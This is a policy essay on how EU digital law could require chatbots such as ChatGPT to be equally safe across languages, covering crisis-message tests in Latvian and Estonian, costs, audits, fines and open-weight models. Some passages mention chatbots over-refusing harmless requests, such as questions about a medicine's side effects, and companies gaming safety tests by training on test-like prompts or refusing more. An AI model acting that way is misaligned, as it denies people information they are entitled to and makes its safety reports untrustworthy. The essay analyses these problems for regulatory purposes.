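OpenAI would first need to estimate how often such conversations happen. It could count the messages its classifiers flag, but a classifier that works poorly in Latvian would give too low a count, as user reports in Burmese did for Facebook. To avoid this, OpenAI could have Latvian speakers check a random sample of anonymised messages that the classifier did not flag. The estimate should include Latvian speakers in other EU countries, whom the user numbers for Latvia leave out.

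The test messages should come from people who know how Latvians talk about suicide, such as crisis line counsellors. Some messages would be explicit, while others would only hint, for example by asking who will look after a pet. Some would leave out Latvian's accent marks or mix in Russian, as people do when they type. The test should include long conversations in which the user gradually loses hope, both with and without a web search. It should also include harmless messages, such as questions from a student writing about a poet's suicide or a mother who wants to help her son.

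Clinicians and Latvian speakers would agree in advance on what makes a reply safe. It should recognise the danger, give no information about methods, avoid agreeing that the situation is hopeless and encourage the user to contact someone. If it includes a crisis line number, the line has to exist and take calls from where the user is, so a Latvian speaker in Dublin needs an Irish number. The simplest way to check the numbers is to call them.

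OpenAI should test the whole product as well as the model, because weaknesses in several safeguards can multiply. The figures in this table are invented.

| | English | Latvian |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages that the model handles badly | 5% | 15% |
| Share of these that the classifier also misses | 20% | 60% |
| Crisis messages for which both safeguards fail | 1% | 9% |

The model and the classifier are each three times as likely to fail in Latvian as in English, but they fail together nine times as often. Out of 1,000 people in a crisis, 90 would get a bad reply and no further help in Latvian, compared with 10 in English. If OpenAI tested only the model, it would find a threefold gap and underestimate the danger.

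Before running the test, OpenAI would have to decide what result it would accept. For instance, it could allow both safeguards to fail for at most 2% of crisis messages in any language, and no more than twice as often as in English. Latvian would meet neither condition in this example. The assessment should also report the margins of error and how often any automated judge agreed with Latvian speakers.

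The company would then have to act on the results. One quick measure would be to lower the classifier score at which Latvian users are shown a crisis line. More people who are not in danger would see the number, but this would do them little harm as long as ChatGPT still answered their questions. Collecting better training data in Latvian would take longer. OpenAI would also need to repeat the test for each major new model.

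All this would be a lot of work for the EU's 24 official languages, and more for other widely spoken ones, such as Arabic and Ukrainian. A small company could reasonably object to the cost, but OpenAI has so many users in the EU that it would struggle to argue that a few thousand test messages per language were disproportionate. It could start with the harms that are most likely to kill someone and add others later.

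Latvians may have to wait some time to read the results. OpenAI's first half-yearly report is due within two months after its new duties begin, so around March 2027, but it doesn't have to include figures by language. OpenAI must send its risk assessment to the Commission and the Irish regulator once it is complete, but doesn't have to publish it until three months after it receives the audit report. If the first audit report arrived a year after the duties began, publication could be as late as spring 2028. OpenAI may also remove confidential information and details that could harm users or weaken its security from the published version, as long as it gives the regulators the full version and its reasons for the removals.

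Researchers may be able to learn more before then. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's measures are adequate. Approved researchers at a university in Riga, for example, could ask for ChatGPT's crisis test results in Latvian. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Most conversations are private, so these researchers would have to send ChatGPT their own test messages.

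## Whether a duty of equal safety could be enforced

OpenAI will have to consider language when it assesses ChatGPT's risks under the DSA, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for ChatGPT in Latvian or any other language. Lawmakers could add one, but its effect would depend on what they required and whether anyone outside the company could check whether ChatGPT met it.

### Four duties applied to one chatbot

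Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of €2 billion offers a chatbot in the EU's 24 official languages, and 300,000 people use it in the smallest of them. The law might require the company to publish safety results for each language, employ staff for each language, meet a minimum safety standard in each, or keep safety results in every language within a set margin of the best.

The costs below are rough estimates, based on the assumptions that native speakers earn €40 an hour, take ten minutes to write a test prompt and need one minute to judge an answer. Each language gets 2,220 harmful prompts, the number calculated earlier for comparing 24 languages, and 2,220 harmless ones.

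| Duty | What the regulator would check | Rough cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results by language | Whether there are figures for all 24 languages and the company used the required method | €780,000 for the first test, €70,000 for each repeat with the same prompts |
| Staff each language | Contracts, working hours and language skills | €6 million a year |
| Meet a minimum standard in each language | Whether any language exceeds fixed limits on unsafe answers and over-refusal | The tests, plus repairs in languages that fail |
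| Stay within a set distance of the best language | The gap between each language and the best one | The tests, plus repairs whenever a gap grows too wide |

Publishing results would be cheap, since the first test in the smallest language would cost about €33,000, or 11 cents per user. But a company that writes its own test can choose prompts that nearly every model refuses and report almost no failures in all 24 languages. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that the AI Act and California's AI safety law, SB 53, rely mainly on self-assessment, in which the company picks the method and defines the harmful behaviour. The DSA initially had a similar weakness. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the law did not define "accuracy", so platforms could report whichever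 measure made them look best. The Commission later required precision and recall as well, but only for moderation tools. For a chatbot, a regulator would have to supply at least some of the prompts itself and keep them secret.

Staffing is the most expensive duty because its cost hardly depends on the number of users. To have one reviewer on duty at all times, a company needs about five people per language. At €50,000 each, they cost 83 cents a year per user in the smallest language and about one cent in a language with 20 million users. A company could comply on paper by hiring people who list Estonian as a second language and giving them English conversations to review. A regulator also learns less from a head count as companies automate their moderation. TikTok, for instance, put hundreds of moderation jobs in the UK at risk when it moved to an AI-led system, according to The Media Leader,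 a trade publication.

A minimum standard requires a smaller test than parity. Suppose the limit is 2% unsafe answers, and the regulator wants a language with a true rate of 1% to have an 80% chance of passing and one at 2% only a 5% chance. The number of harmful prompts per language is

n = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.01 × 0.99))² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 990

The regulator would need about 1,820 prompts in each of the two languages to detect with the same certainty that one has a rate of 2% when the best has 1%, because it would have to estimate both rates. If the smallest language failed, the company might pay for 5,000 new training examples, which would cost about €33,000 at ten minutes each and might not be enough. Training the model on prompts that resemble the test, or making it refuse more, would be cheaper.

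A parity rule also becomes stricter for other languages whenever the best one improves. Suppose no language's rate of unsafe responses may be more than two percentage points above the lowest, and the rates are 2% in English and 3.5% in Estonian. If the company cuts the English rate to 0.5%, it breaks the rule, even though its chatbot has become safer in English and no less safe in Estonian. The company would therefore have a reason to delay the English improvement until Estonian caught up. Requiring companies to explain a gap and close it by a deadline works better than treating it as an automatic offence.

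### Cost and the loss of small languages

Wei and colleagues give the cost objection a legal basis. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, so the burden of a reporting duty has to be proportionate. Their argument concerns recall, the share of violations a system catches, which is costly to measure because violations are rare. If one message in 1,000 comes from someone in a crisis, a company has to read about 50,000 random messages to find 50 such messages.

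Their solution is stratified sampling. The company sorts messages by classifier score, reads a larger share of the high-scoring ones, and then weights the results to represent all messages. In a simulation, this made the estimate much cheaper. But the saving depends on the classifier's accuracy. If it scores Estonian crisis messages almost at random, the high-scoring group will contain few of them, and the company will have to read nearly as many messages as before. Measurement is therefore likely to stay most expensive in the languages with the weakest safeguards.

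The burden on small companies is a stronger objection. A start-up offering the same 24 languages to one million people would also pay €780,000 for its first test, or 78 cents per user. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as the DSA does for its strictest duties, or pay for a shared set of prompts. Sharing prompts would remove most of the burden, because writing them makes up more than 90% of the first test's cost.

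An exemption for small languages would need reliable user numbers, and the existing figures by country are doubtful. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The DSA does not require companies to count users by language.

A company might also respond to a costly duty by dropping its smallest languages. There seems to be no public case of a company withdrawing a product from a language because of a safety rule. The closest example is X, which stopped listing moderators for Dutch but kept serving millions of people in the Netherlands.

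A chatbot company could do much the same by deleting Estonian from its list of supported languages, because the model would still answer in Estonian. A duty based on how many people write in a language would prevent this. The company could then avoid the duty only by blocking Estonian, which would deprive 300,000 people of a useful product and push some of them to write in a language they know less well. A long transition period, or public money for Estonian training data, would make blocking less likely. If a chatbot still failed badly with suicidal users, blocking those conversations and showing a crisis line might be better than leaving the chatbot unchanged.

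### Levelling down, over-refusal and censorship

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that methods for making AI fairer often close a gap by "levelling down", or making results worse for the group that was doing best. In cancer screening, for example, they note that missing more cancers in one group to match another would help nobody. They propose setting minimum rates for every group instead. In the invented case, that would mean applying the 2% limit in each language. A parity rule could achieve something similar if it also barred the company from letting results in its best language get worse.

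Over-refusal needs its own limit, because a company under pressure to reduce unsafe answers could easily worsen the "double penalty" that Yoon and colleagues found. The right balance between unsafe answers and over-refusal depends on the harm. An Estonian user loses a few seconds reading an unnecessary crisis line number, but a refusal to explain a medicine's side effects may leave her without information she needs.

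Censorship is the hardest of these objections to answer, because a government that can require "safe" answers in a language has some control over what people may say and read in it. The LISTOS bill's clause on specific posts is one response to this. If Ethiopia's government had set the safety standard for Tigrinya during the war in Tigray, one side would have decided which reports of atrocities counted as dangerous. A test based on each country's laws, as BabelSafe was, could also count a refusal to discuss a banned political subject as a success.

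More enforcement in a language can do harm even without bad intentions. Meta's Arabic classifier, for example, wrongly removed Palestinians' posts. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by limiting the duty to a few harms, such as help with suicide, death threats and child sexual abuse material, and defining them identically for every language. They could also publish the definitions and assign the testing to a body independent of ministers. An authoritarian government could still pass a worse law and call it language equality, but it could censor people without the EU's example.

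### Audits

Regulators and courts already have several ways to enforce duties like these, but have seldom used them over language.

| Tool | Use over language so far |
|---|---|
| Independent audits under the DSA | Auditors found that some platforms had left out figures by language |
| Formal requests for information | The Commission asked X about the languages its moderators no longer covered |
| Access to data for approved researchers | No publicly known case |
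| Fines under the DSA | No publicly known case |
| Tests by public bodies | AI institutes have tested models in several languages, but not to enforce a law |
| Lawsuits | The Rohingya claim about English-only reporting failed, and the Kenyan case on regional bias is at a preliminary stage |

Audits have gone furthest towards enforcing such a duty. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines the first 19 audit reports. Of the services audited, 17 had to publish figures by language, and auditors found that nine fully complied. Booking.com had omitted accuracy figures for five official languages. Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube had not broken down accuracy by language, and Amazon had organised its data by store. X "declined to engage in a live discussion" with its auditor about moderators' qualifications and language skills, and the auditor concluded that X had not complied.

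X then replaced that auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO, while the other companies kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, which covers August 2024 to June 2025, gives X a positive conclusion on its figures by language. BDO lists two steps, asking X about the figures and checking that they appeared in the published reports, and describes no test of whether the figures were correct. Even a perfect audit of this duty would not have helped Dutch users, because X could comply by truthfully reporting that it had no Dutch moderators.

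An audit of the risk assessment could help users more. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to check how a company identified its risks, "taking into account regional and linguistic aspects", and whether it did so appropriately. They must also judge whether its countermeasures are effective, and test its algorithms if they have reasonable doubts. These rules also cover search engines, so OpenAI's auditor could ask Latvian speakers to test ChatGPT's crisis replies. This part of the audit has stalled at X, where FTI gave a negative opinion on the company's handling of systemic risks but BDO gave none because the European Commission was already investigating the subject.

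The lack of agreed standards weakens all these audits. Zornetta criticises the rules for letting platforms define the benchmarks auditors judge them by. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) does consider it useful that these benchmarks are published, and outsiders can at least see when one is too low. But if a company's benchmark only requires it to have "considered" linguistic differences, it may pass with one sentence in its risk assessment. Auditors could measure compliance with a fixed limit, such as 2% unsafe answers in every language.

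### Data access and tests by regulators

Companies pay their own auditors, so independent researchers are an important check. But BDO's report on X records no cases, up to June 2025, of approved researchers using their right to access internal data. This is unsurprising because the Commission had consulted on the detailed rules only the previous autumn.

A legal right to data matters because companies can withdraw voluntary access. Belli, who co-founded what became Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. Tonneau and colleagues compared hate speech moderation across languages using tweets from September 2022, before Twitter's change. Researchers would now find it harder to repeat that study without a legal right to the data.

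Even the Commission has refused to release the full version of X's risk assessment, including passages X had removed before publication, and it did so without examining the document individually. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, ruled that this was maladministration, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

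Belli sees another obstacle for chatbots, because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Outsiders can't find out how often real users in Estonia receive dangerous answers unless the company shares data or users donate their conversations. A regulator therefore needs its own test to find out whether the chatbot fails more often in Estonian, and company data to find out how many people that affects.

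Belli suggests food law as a model. EU law defines safe food, businesses are responsible for meeting the standard, and national authorities take samples. A regulator could sample a chatbot's replies in the same way through ordinary accounts, so that the company could not prepare a special version for inspection. The first test would cost about €33,000 per language, which even a small country could afford, and a regulator in Estonia, for example, could easily find Estonian speakers to do the work. But no law sets limits for a chatbot's crisis replies like those that food inspectors enforce.

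### Fines and lawsuits

For the invented company, the DSA's maximum fine of 6% of turnover would be €120 million, 20 times the yearly cost of staffing all 24 languages. If not staffing them would save the company €6 million a year, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of paying it were above 5% a year. The chance has probably been lower so far for a failure over language, since no fine for one is publicly known. However, KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that reviewed DSA audits, found that the Commission was stepping up enforcement. The largest DSA fine as of July 2026 was €550 million, imposed on AliExpress for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, according to Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*.

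The Commission has given priority to other subjects. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) emphasises children's safety and addictive design. Still, two recent cases suggest how the Commission could act on language without a new law. On 3 December 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements. Meta had identified this risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through four yearly assessments, according to *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (Xinhua, 2026). *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, a month earlier, the Commission had accused TikTok of not properly analysing some dangers of its video feed that TikTok itself had identified.

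The Commission could apply the same reasoning to language, arguing that Meta's risk assessments named language errors by reviewers and classifiers as a risk without properly assessing them. It would need evidence of harm, though. In the scam case it could cite billions of views of fraudulent ads, but no one has comparable figures for threats that Facebook missed in Latvian. Such a case would also be slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and more than two and a half years later had reached only preliminary findings.

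Individuals have an even harder task. The European Digital Media Observatory describes a Latvian fact-checker who reported AI-generated videos to Meta in which well-known doctors and journalists appeared to say that vaccines kill. A month later, Meta replied that it had found no violation. Latvia's DSA authority advised her to file a formal complaint with evidence. She could show that Meta had left up a false video, but not that it would have removed the same video in English. To prove unequal treatment, she would need error rates for both languages, which only Meta can measure well. Publishing results by language would make lawsuits and complaints easier, though it wouldn't by itself make anyone safer.

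### Arabic, Romani and users in Ethiopia

The EU's duties protect Estonian better than Arabic or Romani, even when the speakers live in the same city. The DSA's disclosure rule covers only official languages, and The Media Leader noted that most platforms published moderator counts only for those. A company with two million Arabic-speaking users in the EU and 300,000 Estonian-speaking ones would have to report accuracy only for Estonian. Legislators probably chose official languages because the list is short and treats the member states equally.

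The duty to assess risk extends to Arabic and Romani, but someone has to insist on it. In its 2026 overview of countermeasures, the European Board for Digital Services attributes the call for moderators who know regional languages and dialects to civil society organisations, not to the companies. A better rule would cover every language that more than a certain number of people in the EU use on the service. For Romani, which has several dialects, regulators would also need help from Roma organisations to decide what to test.

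Users in Ethiopia get little from any of this, because the DSA protects people in the EU, whatever their nationality, and its risk assessments concern risks there. Wei and colleagues expect other countries to copy parts of the DSA, partly because companies will already have built the systems it requires. But to enforce such rules, a country also needs power over the company. A government that cannot seize a company's assets will struggle to collect a fine, and Meta told the Kenyan court that it had no staff in Kenya.

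European protections may spread further through chatbots than through social networks. If the invented company trained its model to respond better to suicidal Amharic speakers in Germany, people in Ethiopia using the same model would benefit immediately. They would not benefit from German crisis line numbers, or from reviewers who handle only European conversations. The company could also limit an improvement to European users, for example by adding it only to the instructions the chatbot receives in Europe. EU law would not require the company to extend the improvement elsewhere.

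### Open-weight models

All four duties assume that one company trains the model and runs the product. But anyone can run an open-weight model, so the developer may not know who uses it or in which languages. Some of the widest language gaps in the tests described earlier were in open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Large 3.

The developer could still test the model before release and publish the results by language. It could also meet a minimum standard or a parity rule at release, but a user could later retrain the model and weaken its refusals in every language. A staffing duty would make little sense, because the developer doesn't see the conversations and has nothing to review. If someone discovered after release that the model gave dangerous advice in Estonian, the developer could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it.

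The organisation that builds a product on the model can protect users better than the model's developer can. A clinic in Tallinn that offers patients an Estonian chatbot knows which language they use, can add a filter and a crisis line, and can switch the chatbot off. It would need to test only the languages it serves, and could start from the developer's published results. But it may not be able to repair a model that understands Estonian poorly, so the developer should have to disclose such weaknesses. This division of duties does not work when someone runs a small model privately on a laptop, because no provider sits between the developer and the user.

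Open models are at least the easiest to inspect. A regulator can run one on its own computers, send it any number of prompts without the developer's permission, and examine the probabilities behind its answers, as Shah and colleagues did in 38 languages. The regulator could publish the results so a clinic could see how a model performs in Estonian before choosing it.
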